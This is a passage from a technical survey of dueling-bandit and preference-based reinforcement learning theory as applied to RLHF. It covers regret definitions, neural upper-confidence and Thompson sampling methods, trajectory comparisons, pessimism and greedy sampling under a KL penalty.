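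*Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) describes the basic dueling bandit problem. There are $K$ arms and a table of probabilities $q_{ij}$ that arm $i$ beats arm $j$. The table never changes, the duels are independent, and the learner must find the best arm. With 100 arms the table has 4,950 pairs, and without further assumptions a duel between two arms gives no information about any other pair.

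The contextual version replaces the table with an unknown reward function $f(x)$, where $x$ is a list of numerical features describing a context and an arm. In each round, a context arrives and the learner picks two arms for it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first arm wins with probability $\sigma(f(x_1)-f(x_2))$. Similar combinations of context and arm have similar features, so a duel in one context can help the learner choose arms in another.

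In *Neural Dueling Bandits*, Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024) map this problem onto RLHF. A prompt is a context, the candidate responses are the arms, and a person's comparison is a duel. The function $f$ is the true reward that the reward model is trained to estimate.

### What the mapping leaves out

In a bandit problem, the learner's choice has no effect on the next context. This simplification is reasonable for a single chatbot response, which can count as one arm with one reward. It works poorly for a robot, because each step changes the robot's state and the reward for a good step may come only much later.

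The mapping also leaves out policy training. A bandit scores every arm and picks the best, so its behaviour changes as soon as its reward estimates do. In RLHF, the policy must be trained again to change its behaviour, and that training can stop short of the best policy or exploit errors in the reward model. Best-of-$n$ sampling is the closest language-model method to a bandit, because it also scores a list of options and picks the highest-scoring one.

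A system cannot list every possible response, however, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. In practice, the policy generates a handful of candidates and the system treats those as the arms. Regret then compares the chosen pair with the best candidate, not the best possible response, so a learner that picks the best of several poor candidates has zero regret. The theory therefore covers how well a system chooses among the responses it has, but not how the policy learns to generate better ones.

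### What a bad pair costs

Let $x^*$ be the best arm on offer in a round, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the two that the learner picks. The two most common definitions of regret for that round are

$$r^{\text{average}} = f(x^*) - \frac{f(x_1)+f(x_2)}{2}, \qquad r^{\text{weak}} = f(x^*) - \max\{f(x_1), f(x_2)\}.$$

If the best reward is 1.0 and the chosen pair has rewards of 0.8 and 0.4, the average regret is 0.4 and the weak regret is 0.2. The strong regret, which counts only the worse arm, is 0.6. The cumulative regret is the sum of the regrets from each round.

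Weak regret suits a service whose users see two options, such as two restaurant recommendations, and use the better one. Average regret is more useful when the worse option can do harm. *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Oh, Park and Paik, 2025) gives the example of a clinical trial. A chatbot that shows live users two answers side by side falls between these cases, because the user can keep the better answer but has to read both, and a bad answer might mislead them.

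How much regret exploration adds depends on how regret is defined. Weak regret is zero whenever the pair includes the best arm, so the learner can keep testing other arms against it without adding regret. *Dueling Bandits With Weak Regret* (2017) uses this property to keep the expected total regret below a constant, however long the learner runs. In a simulation with 50 arms, where the better arm won each duel 80% of the time, its algorithm found the best arm after about 500 duels. Under average regret, testing an inferior arm always adds regret, and usually the only way to avoid regret entirely is to compare the best arm with itself. Busa-Fekete and colleagues interpret such a duel as a decision to stop gathering information and commit to that arm.

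Neither definition fits paid labellers very well. They charge the same to compare two terrible responses as two excellent ones, and a terrible response does them little harm. The developer cares about the number of comparisons needed to find a good policy, known in bandit theory as sample complexity.

A learner that finds the best arm quickly can also have low regret, if it explores first and then commits to that arm. Suppose it has 10,000 rounds, regret is at most 1 per round, and it explores until the chance of having picked the wrong arm is one in 10,000. A mistake then adds at most $10{,}000 \times 1/10{,}000 = 1$ to the expected total regret. A learner that tries to keep regret low may find the best arm more slowly, because it may avoid an informative comparison between two mediocre arms.

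### How Neural Dueling Bandits picks a pair

Earlier algorithms for contextual dueling bandits mostly assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of the features. Verma and colleagues replace this sum with a neural network $R_\theta$. Each round has four steps:

1. Retrain the network on all past duels.
2. Pick the arm with the highest predicted reward as the first arm, $x_1$.
3. Pick as the second arm the one with the highest value of $R_\theta(x) + \nu\,u(x,x_1)$, where $u(x,x_1)$ is the uncertainty about how much better or worse $x$ is than $x_1$, and $\nu$ sets how much that uncertainty counts.
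4. Ask which of the two is better and add the answer to the archive.

The loss in the first step is the usual one for comparisons, plus a penalty for moving away from the initial weights $\theta_0$:

$$-\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \log\sigma\big(R_\theta(A_i)-R_\theta(B_i)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2,$$

where $m$ is the width of the network's layers and $A_i$ is the winner of duel $i$.

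The rule in the third step is an upper confidence bound because it ranks each arm by how good it could plausibly be. Suppose responses A, B and C have predicted rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. The learner picks A first. It has compared many pairs like A and B, so the uncertainty about their difference is only 0.05, but C is unlike anything it has seen and has an uncertainty of 0.7. With $\nu=1$, adding the uncertainty to the predicted reward gives totals of 0.6 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.8 for C, so the learner compares A with C. If the predictions stay the same and the uncertainty about C falls below 0.5, A has the highest total and the learner compares A with itself. Choosing A twice is sensible when a user sees the result, but it wastes a paid comparison.

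The uncertainty concerns the difference between two arms because duels reveal only differences. To compute it, the algorithm describes each arm by the gradient of the network's output at its initial weights, which lists how much a small change in each weight would change the arm's score. Let $d$ be the difference between two arms' gradients, divided by $\sqrt m$, and let $d_i$ be the same quantity for past duel $i$. Then

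$$u^2 = c\,d^\top V^{-1} d, \qquad V = cI + \sum_i d_i d_i^\top,$$

where $c$ is a constant. With $c=1$, two arms that differ by one unit in a single feature, say accuracy, start with an uncertainty of 1. It falls to 0.5 after three duels between pairs that differ in the same way, and to 0.1 after 99. Two arms that differ only in tone keep an uncertainty of 1 throughout. Shen and colleagues' rule for choosing batches of pairs uses a very similar matrix.

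A second version of the algorithm uses Thompson sampling to choose the second arm. The first arm, $x_1$, is still the one with the best predicted reward. For every arm $x$, the algorithm draws a value for the advantage over $x_1$ from a normal distribution with mean $R_\theta(x)-R_\theta(x_1)$ and standard deviation $\nu u(x,x_1)$, and it picks the arm with the highest draw. The double Thompson sampling that Dwaracherla and colleagues tried on a language model uses random draws to choose both arms.

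### Why regret grows slowly

The proof starts from a guarantee about the reward model. If the network is wide enough, then with high probability the true reward gap between any two arms on offer differs from the predicted gap by at most $w(x,x')=\nu u(x,x')$, plus a small error that shrinks as the width grows. Leaving out that small error, the shortfall of the first arm is

$$f(x^*)-f(x_1) \le R_\theta(x^*)-R_\theta(x_1)+w(x^*,x_1) \le R_\theta(x_2)-R_\theta(x_1)+w(x_2,x_1) \le w(x_2,x_1).$$

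The first inequality is the guarantee. The second holds because the learner chose $x_2$ for having the highest total, so $x^*$ cannot have a higher one. The third holds because $x_1$ has the highest predicted reward. By the guarantee again, the reward of $x_2$ is within $2w(x_2,x_1)$ of the best, so the round's average regret is at most $1.5\,w(x_2,x_1)$.

The learner can therefore lose a lot in a round only if it is very uncertain about the pair it chose, and the duel reduces precisely that uncertainty. Adding up the rounds gives a cumulative regret of

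$$\tilde O\left(\left(\frac{\sqrt{\tilde d}}{\kappa}+B\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{\kappa}}\right)\sqrt{\tilde d\,T}\right)$$

after $T$ duels, where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. If the other quantities stay fixed, four times as many duels double the total regret and halve the regret per duel. The same bound holds for both versions of the algorithm, and for weak regret, which is never larger than average regret.

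$B$ is large if the true reward is hard for the network to represent. The effective dimension, $\tilde d$, measures how many independent ways the arms differ. It is

$$\tilde d = \sum_j \log\left(1+\frac{\kappa}{\lambda}\mu_j\right),$$

where $\mu_j$ is the total squared variation along direction $j$, taken over every pair of arms in every round. Directions in which the arms barely differ add almost nothing. The effective dimension can therefore be much smaller than the number of weights, as *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (2019) notes for NeuralUCB, the one-arm algorithm on which the dueling version builds. The dueling version counts pairs of arms where NeuralUCB counts single arms, so Verma and colleagues expect its effective dimension to be larger and its bound to be worse.

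The last quantity, $\kappa$, is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible reward gaps. If rewards lie between $-1$ and 1, the largest gap is 2, where the slope is $0.88\times0.12\approx0.105$, so dividing by $\kappa$ multiplies the bound by about 9.5. If rewards lie between $-3$ and 3, the factor is about 400. Large gaps are hard to measure because the winner is nearly certain. Increasing the gap from 0 to 0.5 raises the better option's chance of winning from 50% to 62%, but increasing it from 2 to 2.5 raises that chance only from 88% to 92%.

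The bound is pessimistic because it applies the smallest slope to every duel. Once a learner has become good, it mostly compares strong arms with similar rewards, where the slope is close to its maximum of 0.25. *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020) removed $\kappa$ from the main term of the bound for learners that pick one arm at a time and have linear rewards. The argument doesn't carry over directly to dueling bandits, where regret is measured in reward, because it relies on measuring regret in the chance of success, which barely changes where the logistic curve is flat. *Neural Logistic Bandits* (2025) still lists the bound of Verma and colleagues with the full $\kappa$ factor.

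The bound is loose. With an effective dimension of 10, rewards between $-1$ and 1, a 5% chance of failure, gradient differences of length at most 1, and $B$ generously set to zero, it is about $262\sqrt T$. Regret can never exceed 2 per round, or $2T$ in total, so the bound is uninformative until about 17,000 duels, when $262\sqrt T$ drops below $2T$.

### Networks wide enough for the proof

The proof treats the network as a linear model. After $t$ duels, the weights are within a distance of $2\sqrt{t/(m\lambda)}$ of their initial values. In a very wide network this distance is tiny, so the output changes almost linearly with the weights, and the known results for linear bandits apply. But such a network only reweights the features it had at random initialisation and doesn't learn new ones. A reward model for a chatbot starts from a pretrained language model, and fine-tuning can change its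 features considerably.

The required network width grows roughly as $T^{14}$, where $T$ is the number of duels. For 100 duels, that is $10^{28}$, before counting constants that also depend on the network's depth. Verma and colleagues used a width of 50 in their experiments.

Their code departs from the theory in other ways. It recomputes the gradients at the current weights, penalises the size of the weights instead of their distance from their initial values, and retrains only every 20 duels. It also sets $\nu$ to 1, although with their settings and rewards between $-1$ and 1, the theorem would require a value above 8 even if the effective dimension were only 1. These are sensible practical choices, but they make good results stronger evidence for the algorithm than for the theorem.

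The main experiments used five arms with five features each and two made-up reward functions, $10(x^\top\theta)^2$ and $\cos(3x^\top\theta)$, with answers drawn from the Bradley-Terry model. Over 20 runs, both versions had lower regret than three algorithms that assume a linear reward. Those algorithms are easy to beat here, since no linear function resembles a square or a cosine over a range centred on zero. The square function also averages about 5.6, well outside the range the theorem assumes.

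A more relevant test used ChatGPT, which wrote 50 responses to each prompt. A standard sentence-embedding model converted each prompt and response to a list of numbers, and a reward model trained on Anthropic's public comparisons served as the true reward. The algorithms picked pairs with higher rewards than their linear counterparts or random choice did, and the upper-confidence version did best. This shows that the method can find good responses among those available. The experiment did not update ChatGPT, and Verma and colleagues left for future work whether training on the selected pairs would improve a language model.

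### A bound that can be linear

Deb, Zuo and colleagues (2023) raise a more basic objection in *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression*. They show that the regret bounds for NeuralUCB and its Thompson-sampling counterpart, NeuralTS, can grow linearly with $T$. Such a bound is useless because a learner that picks arms at random also has linear regret.

They consider each direction in which the arms vary. A direction along which the arms vary a lot adds to the effective dimension. If the arms vary only a little along a direction but the reward still depends on it, the network needs large weights to represent the reward, which adds to the quantity that corresponds to $B$. With $K$ new arms in each of $T$ rounds, there are $TK$ directions. If the reward depends on all of them, each adds to one of the two quantities, so the bound grows at least linearly.

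The proof mistakenly requires a list of rewards that lies at 45 degrees to every direction at once, which is impossible in more than two dimensions. The conclusion still holds after a small correction, because rewards between $-1$ and 1 can depend on every direction strongly enough to make the bound linear up to a logarithmic factor.

The bound for Neural Dueling Bandits came later, but it multiplies the same kinds of quantities, so the objection very likely applies to it too. However, Deb and colleagues' proof is only about the bounds, so NeuralUCB's actual regret could be far lower than its bound.

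Defenders of these bounds reply that the bad case is unusual. Deb and colleagues accept that the effective dimension grows only logarithmically if the variation falls off quickly from one direction to the next. *Neural Thompson Sampling* (2020) shows that it stays bounded if all the arms lie close to a low-dimensional subspace of the network's features. *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Neural Contextual Bandits* (2022) shows that the other term stays constant if the true reward belongs to the class of functions that an infinitely wide network represents easily. Both conditions are plausible for human preferences, which probably depend on far fewer qualities than a network has weights, but nobody has a practical way to check them for a chatbot.

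*Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2025) avoids the problem by assuming that the set of arms never changes, which limits the effective dimension no matter how long the learner runs. This assumption suits a shop with a fixed catalogue but not language models, where each prompt brings new responses.

Deb and colleagues also propose algorithms whose regret bounds don't contain the effective dimension. A network scores every arm, and the learner picks one at random, with lower probability the further its score is below the best. The simpler algorithm's regret grows as $\sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithms, even if an adversary chooses the contexts. The factor of $\sqrt K$ is only 4 for 16 candidate responses. But these algorithms learn from a numerical outcome for a single arm, so they would need to be adapted to comparisons. Their proofs also assume wide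 networks.

### Measuring uncertainty in the last layer

The matrix $V$ has a row and a column for every weight in the network. The network in the main experiments of Verma and colleagues has about 2,800 weights, so $V$ has about 8 million entries. For a reward model with 9 billion weights, $V$ would have about $8\times10^{19}$ entries.

Oh and colleagues make the method practical by building the matrix only from the inputs to the network's last layer, an approach called shallow exploration. They still train the whole network on the comparisons, but treat everything below the last layer as fixed when they calculate uncertainty. A last layer with 4,000 inputs needs a matrix of only 16 million entries, even if the layers beneath it have billions of weights. In their tests, this ran about 28 times as fast as using every weight.

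It also reduces the width that the proof requires from $T^{14}$ to $T^6$. In ordinary bandits with shallow exploration, an exact formula for the last layer's weights makes it easy to show that they stay small, but the logistic loss has no such formula. Oh and colleagues therefore first prove a loose limit on the weights, then combine it with the network's width to get a much tighter one, which they put back into the analysis. For 100 duels, the required width falls from $10^{28}$ to $10^{12}$, which is still far beyond any real network.

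Their other change is to weight each comparison by the inverse of its estimated variance, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted chance that the first arm wins. A duel between equals gets a weight of 4, and a duel with a predicted reward gap of 3 gets a weight of 22. The main term of the regret bound changes from $d\sqrt T$ to

$$d\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t p_t(1-p_t)},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $p_t$ is the true chance that the first arm wins duel $t$. If the outcomes are nearly certain, this is a big improvement.

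Oh and colleagues assume that rewards lie between $-1$ and 1. With Bradley-Terry preferences, the variance of each comparison is then always between 0.105 and 0.25, so the new main term is between $0.32\,d\sqrt T$ and $0.5\,d\sqrt T$. The saving is smallest for a successful learner, because it mostly compares arms that are almost equally good, and the variance of those comparisons is close to 0.25.

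The weighting could even be harmful with human labellers. If the predicted gap is 3 and a person presses the wrong key, the answer shifts the scores ten times as much as an answer to an even pair, compared with about twice as much without the weighting. The 2017 robot and Atari system instead limited the effect of surprising answers.

In an experiment on a public dataset where the better arm always won, which is more consistent than people ever are, the weighted version of one algorithm had a regret of 0.017 after 200 rounds, compared with 0.199 for the unweighted version. On three synthetic reward functions with five arms, five features and noisy answers, all the new algorithms had lower average regret than Neural Dueling Bandits and the linear methods. In larger tests with 100 features or networks up to 1,000 units wide, regret per round was still falling after 10,000 rounds. The results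 are good evidence that last-layer uncertainty is enough on small problems. But all the labels came from formulas or existing datasets, so the experiments don't show how well it would work with inconsistent people.

Human answers also tend to arrive late, after the learner has chosen more pairs. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026) extends the theory to this case. The bound keeps its $\tilde d\sqrt T/\kappa$ form with an added factor for the delay, so a learner can still improve while it waits. The proof again needs very wide networks.

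### Choosing the prompt as well

In the problems so far, the learner doesn't choose the context. A developer who pays for labels can choose the prompts too. Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025) design an algorithm for this, Neural-ADB, in *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*. It first selects the prompt that has the pair of responses whose difference in reward is most uncertain. For that prompt, it takes the response with the highest predicted reward and compares it to another chosen by an upper confidence bound or Thompson sampling. Unlike Neural Dueling Bandits, it never wastes a label by comparing a response with itself.

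Neural-ADB also has a more suitable goal for paid labelling. Instead of adding up regret during collection, it considers the final policy and asks how far its choice falls short on the worst prompt:

$$\Delta = \max_{c}\Big[\max_a f(c,a) - f(c,\pi(c))\Big].$$

Under this standard, a policy that is excellent on 999 prompts and terrible on one counts as terrible. The choice of prompts therefore matters, since random choice may rarely reach the prompt where the policy is worst.

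However, the pair of responses that leads the learner to choose a prompt may not be the pair that people then compare. If the learner chooses a prompt because of uncertainty about two mediocre responses but then selects two good ones for comparison, that uncertainty may remain, and the learner may choose the same prompt again.

Verma and colleagues state that the worst shortfall shrinks as $\sqrt{\tilde d/T}$, but the proof has a gap. It requires uncertainty to fall in every direction of the network's gradient space as duels accumulate. Each duel adds information along one direction, so $T$ duels can cover at most $T$ directions, and a network wide enough for the rest of the proof has far more than $T$ weights. In the remaining directions, the uncertainty never falls below its starting level. The rate may still be right, because real prompts and responses need not vary in all those directions,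 but proving it would take a different argument.

The experiments are therefore the better evidence. They used three synthetic reward functions, with 20 features, 10 arms and a network of width 50, over 10 runs. The upper-confidence version of Neural-ADB had the smallest worst-case shortfall on two of the three functions, and the lowest average shortfall and average regret on all three. Its competitors included random choice and neural versions of earlier methods for choosing prompts and pairs. Its network was no larger than those of the neural competitors, so the way Neural-ADB selects pairs probably helps.

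Verma and colleagues leave language models to future work, and their setting is far from that of Asghari and colleagues, whose 9-billion-parameter policy changed the available responses whenever it was updated. Verma and colleagues' theory allows the arms to change but doesn't model how the learner's own training changes them. It also assumes that a single reward explains every comparison, so each prompt has a best response. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, there may be no best response.

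Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiment with Gemini Nano is probably the closest anyone has come to using a bandit rule on a full-sized language model. Because its policy never changed, the experiment closely resembles a contextual dueling bandit. But it measured uncertainty with an ensemble instead of a matrix of gradients, so none of the bounds above applies to it.

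## What can be proved when whole trajectories are compared, and must the learner explore on purpose?

If a person compares two 50-step attempts by a robot, the learner gets one bit of feedback about 100 choices, whereas a dueling bandit gets one bit for each pair of arms. The learner also may not know how its actions change the state, so it can't predict which trajectories a policy will produce. And the person compares two trajectories, while the learner has to choose between policies, each of which can produce many.

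A trajectory's score need not be a sum over its steps. Someone judging a delivery robot may care a lot about whether it dropped the parcel and very little about whether it did so once or twice. After the first drop, being careful matters less, so the robot's best action depends on its history as well as its current state. Letting policies depend on history makes the number of them enormous. With only two states, two actions and ten steps, there are 2,046 possible histories of states. A policy can pick either action after each one, so there are $2^{2046}$, or about $10^{616}$, policies.

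### Keeping every policy that could be the best

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, prove one of the first regret bounds for this problem. They describe each trajectory $\tau$ by a known list of $d$ features, $\phi(\tau)$, and assume that its score is a weighted sum of them, $w^\top\phi(\tau)$, with unknown weights. People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. If the learner knows the transition probabilities (how likely each action is to lead to each next state), it can also calculate $\phi(\pi)$, the average features of a policy's trajectories. Each round has four steps:

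1. Fit the weights $\hat w$ to all past comparisons.
2. Keep a policy $\pi$ only if no other policy $\pi'$ beats it by more than the uncertainty about their difference, so that $\hat w^\top(\phi(\pi')-\phi(\pi)) \le u(\pi,\pi')$.
3. Of the policies kept, run the two whose difference is most uncertain.
4. Ask which of the two trajectories is better and add the answer to the archive.

The uncertainty $u$ has the same form as in Neural Dueling Bandits, but it uses the features of policies instead of a network's gradients. Suppose there are four policies.

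| Policy | Estimated score | Uncertainty about its gap to A | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | | Yes |
| B | 4.8 | 0.5 | Yes |
| C | 3.5 | 2.0 | Yes |
| D | 4.6 | 0.3 | No |

D has a higher estimated score than C, but the comparisons already show that D is worse than A. C's estimated score is 1.5 below A's, which is within the uncertainty of 2.0, so C could still be the best. If the uncertainty about the gap between B and C is 2.2, the learner runs B and C. Neural Dueling Bandits would always include A, the current favourite.

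The best policy almost certainly survives the second step, because the estimate of any gap is off by at most $u$. Any other policy that survives has an estimated shortfall of at most $u$, so its true shortfall is at most $2u$. Since the learner runs the most uncertain pair of survivors, the round's regret is at most twice the uncertainty about that pair. Comparing the pair then reduces that uncertainty.

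After $T$ comparisons, the total regret is at most of order $d\sqrt T/\kappa$, ignoring logarithmic factors and the assumed limits on feature and weight size. As before, $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible score gaps. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states because the transition probabilities are known. It depends on the number of steps only through the size of the features, which can grow with trajectory length.

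If the transition probabilities are unknown, the learner estimates them from the trajectories it has seen and adds uncertainty for actions it has rarely tried. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, this adds regret of order

$$H^2\sqrt{SAdT} + H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AdT}.$$

For 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and 10 features, the term for learning the transitions is about $82{,}000\sqrt T$ before constants, compared with $10\sqrt T/\kappa$ for learning the preferences. Unless $\kappa$ is tiny, most of the bound comes from learning the transitions. The algorithm asks for a comparison in every round, but a developer could run the robot without a labeller to learn how the environment works.

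The main obstacle is computation, because the second step compares every policy with every other, and Pacchiano and colleagues don't give a practical way to search such a large set.

### Beyond weighted sums of features

*Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) keeps this strategy but drops the assumption of a weighted sum. Its algorithm, PbOP, needs two known function classes, one containing the true preference probabilities and the other the true transition probabilities. It also assumes that some policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy.

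PbOP fits a preference function to the past comparisons, then considers every function in the class whose predictions for those pairs are similar to the fitted function's. A new pair is uncertain if these functions' predictions for it differ, as with the members of an ensemble. PbOP keeps the policies that could plausibly win half their comparisons against every rival, and runs the two whose comparison has the greatest combined uncertainty about preferences and transitions.

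Its regret, measured in the probability of winning instead of in reward, is at most of order

$$\sqrt{d_{\text{env}}\,H K\log N_{\text{env}}} + \sqrt{d_{\text{pref}}\,K\log N_{\text{pref}}}$$

after $K$ comparisons. Each $N$ is the number of functions needed to approximate every member of a class closely. Each $d$ is an *eluder dimension*, the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which every new input can still surprise a learner who has seen all the earlier ones. For a linear function of ten features it is about ten, up to a logarithm, since the answers in ten independent directions determine the rest. If every pair of trajectories had its own unrelated probability, every pair could be a surprise.

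For linear classes, Chen, Zhong and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a factor of about $\sqrt H$. They extend PbOP to rounds in which people compare $n$ trajectories with each other. Ten trajectories make 45 pairs, so for a fixed number of trajectories the preference term shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt n$. This would help where robot time costs more than labelling. However, PbOP also has to search all the policies, and Chen, Zhong and colleagues describe it as computationally inefficient.

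### An algorithm that can be run

*Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) avoids the search. It assumes that a trajectory's score is the sum of its rewards at each step, each between 0 and 1. It also assumes that rewards and transition probabilities vary smoothly with the state and action, as defined by a *kernel*, a formula for how similar two inputs are. Kernel models can represent many functions that are not linear in any short list of features.

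The PROSTO algorithm fits a reward function to the comparisons and adds a random function to it. It then plans backwards from the last step to find the best actions for the altered reward. It does this twice with independent random functions, runs the two resulting policies, and collects a preference between the two trajectories.

PROSTO uses random functions because the uncertainty about a trajectory is not the sum of the uncertainties about its steps. Suppose the comparisons show that two moves are worth 3 together, but not how much each is worth. A fixed bonus for each uncertain move would make the robot repeat the pair to learn a total it already knows. A random draw might value the moves at 2.5 and 0.5, or at 1 and 2, but the total stays close to 3. The draw therefore changes the ranking of trajectories that contain only one of the moves, which are the ones worth comparing. The learner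 can also make the draw before it knows which states it will visit.

PROSTO's running time is polynomial in the number of comparisons, but its regret bound grows much faster than $\sqrt K$. Ignoring logarithms, it is proportional to

$$K^{\,1-\frac{(b-1)^2}{2b(b+1)}}, \qquad b = 1+\frac{2\nu}{m},$$

where $\nu$ measures how smooth the functions are and $m$ is the number of dimensions of the state and action together. There are further factors of at least $H^{2.5}$ and $1/\kappa$. With $b=2$ the bound grows as $K^{0.92}$, so halving the regret per comparison takes about 4,000 times as many comparisons, whereas a $\sqrt K$ bound would need four times as many. For a robot with 20 dimensions and a common smoothness setting of $\nu=2.5$, halving it takes about $10^{27}$ times as many. The theorem shows that the learner eventually approaches the best policy, but it says nothing useful about how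 many comparisons a real robot needs.

### When no more comparisons are coming

These algorithms can correct a mistaken estimate by trying the behaviour and asking about it, which is impossible with a fixed dataset. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study the fixed-dataset case for a reward that is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. They prove that with $n$ comparisons, the error in the fitted weights shrinks as $\sqrt{d/n}$, if the error in each direction counts in proportion to how well the data cover that direction. But they also construct a problem with four actions in which the policy that maximises the fitted reward stays at least 0.1 short of the best policy on average, however large $n$ is.

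In a simpler example, a reward model fits well but still leads to a bad choice. Let responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0 and $-2$. People have compared A with B 10,000 times, but C with B only once. There is a 12% chance that C won that comparison. If it did, the best-fitting score for C is as high as the model allows, because C has no recorded losses. The reward model then predicts people's choices between A and B almost perfectly, but the policy that maximises its score picks C, whose true reward is 3 less than A's. The expected loss is at least $0.12\times3=0.36$, and another million comparisons between A and B wouldn't reduce it.

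Zhu and colleagues therefore judge each policy by a cautious estimate of its reward:

$$\hat J(\pi) = \hat\theta^\top(\phi(\pi)-v) - c\,\sqrt{(\phi(\pi)-v)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(\pi)-v)}.$$

Here $\hat\theta$ contains the fitted weights, $\Sigma$ records which feature differences the comparisons cover, and $c$ sets the degree of caution. The vector $v$ describes a reference response, which the formula needs because comparisons determine only differences in reward. Choosing responses by this cautious estimate is called *pessimism*. With B as the reference, A's lead is 1 ± 0.05, so its cautious estimate is about 0.95. C has a single win, which is compatible with almost any reward, so its cautious estimate is far below zero and the policy picks A.

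In the four-action problem, the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. More generally, the guarantee depends on how well the comparisons cover the best policy's behaviour. If people never compared anything like the best response, a pessimistic learner won't find it, but it can still do about as well as the best policy the data cover. The same rate holds when people compare whole trajectories, with each trajectory's features summed over its steps.

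This method can't be used directly with a neural reward model, because the range of plausible networks is too hard to compute. Zhu and colleagues see the KL penalty as a practical substitute, since it keeps the policy close to the kinds of responses people have compared. The substitute is rough because it penalises every departure from the reference policy, including changes that thousands of comparisons support.

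### The case for exploring on purpose

Uncertainty about a behaviour is a reason to avoid it when the data are fixed, but it can be a reason to try it when people can still compare it with others. If the learner tries C because it might be excellent, a few comparisons will show that it is bad. If the learner avoids a response that is excellent, it may never get the comparisons that would show this.

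Optimistic algorithms therefore add a bonus for uncertainty, as Neural Dueling Bandits does with its upper confidence bound. Other algorithms use Thompson sampling, and PROSTO's random functions work in much the same way. Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, apply Thompson sampling to estimates of the total reward each action will lead to. They prove that regret, averaged over the problems the learner considers possible, grows as $\sqrt T$. They also suggest comparing a trajectory from the newest policy with one from an older policy, which they argue balances trying new behaviour with using what the learner knows.

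Computing confidence ranges for reward functions, or drawing plausible ones at random, takes a lot of computation with large networks. A much simpler method would fit the reward model, use the policy that is best under it, and rely on that policy's ordinary randomness to produce informative pairs.

### Why a KL penalty can make exploration unnecessary

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* contains a proof that this simple approach, called greedy sampling, is enough when the goal includes a KL penalty. In each round, the first response comes from the policy that is optimal for the latest fitted reward and the second comes from the reference policy. The learner refits the reward to all the comparisons and repeats, without any bonus for uncertainty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret after $T$ comparisons is at most of order

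$$e^{1/\beta}\, d_E \log(NT),$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, $d_E$ is an eluder dimension and $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions. If $d_E$ stays fixed, going from 10,000 to a million comparisons multiplies a bound of order $\sqrt T$ by 10, but $\log T$ by only 1.5.

The penalty helps in two ways. First, it reduces the loss from small errors in the reward. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, and $\beta=1$. If the reward model wrongly scores the first response 0.2 higher, the policy writes it 55% of the time and loses 0.005. An error of 0.1 loses about 0.00125, so halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter. A policy without the penalty always picks the response with the higher score, so it can lose nearly 0.2 from an error of 0.2. If errors shrink as $1/\sqrt t$, losses proportional to the error add up to about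 $2\sqrt T$, while losses proportional to its square add up to about $\log T$.

Second, when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty keeps the best policy's probabilities within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of the reference policy's. The reference policy generates one response in every pair, so it produces each response at least $e^{-1/\beta}$ times as often as the best policy would. The comparisons therefore cover all the candidate policies without the learner deliberately exploring unfamiliar behaviour.

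The bound grows rapidly as the penalty weakens, so a greedy learner can take a long time to succeed. The factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is 2.7 for $\beta=1$, about 22,000 for $\beta=0.1$ and 485 million for $\beta=0.05$, and with no penalty the bound is infinite. Suppose $\beta=0.1$, one response is worth 1 and all the others are worth 0, and the reference policy produces the good one once in 22,000 attempts. The best penalised policy produces it half the time, but if the other responses give no information about its value, a greedy learner will make about 11,000 comparisons on average before seeing it.

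The paper's simulations used linear models with six actions and $1/\beta=1$. Greedy sampling's regret grew at nearly the same rate as the optimistic methods' regret but ended slightly higher. At that setting the factor is only 2.7, so this was an easy test for greedy sampling.

The paper also proves that, on a fixed dataset and with a KL penalty, the policy that is best for the fitted reward can get close to the optimum without pessimism. This seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues, but the result requires the dataset to cover the responses that the reference policy writes. In the example above, the single comparison involving C would be poor coverage unless the reference policy almost never wrote C, in which case the penalty would make C unattractive. The required number of comparisons contains the factor $(6/\beta)\,e^{2/\beta+1}$, which is about 120 for $\beta=1$ and 80 billion for $\beta=0.1$.

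Much of the dispute over exploration comes from a difference in goals. Analyses of greedy sampling include the KL penalty in regret, so a policy can have no regret even if it rarely produces a better response that is unlikely under the reference policy. Most defenders of exploration want the highest reward and treat the penalty as a means to that end. A developer who wants the model to stay close to the reference policy therefore has little reason to explore, but there is good reason to consider it if the developer hopes that many rounds of comparisons will lead to behaviour the reference policy almost never produces.

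### When the better response nearly always wins

The greedy proof also relies on rewards between 0 and 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, even the worst response then wins at least 27% of its comparisons with the best. With a reward gap of 5, the worse response wins about once in 150 comparisons, and with a gap of 10, about once in 22,000.

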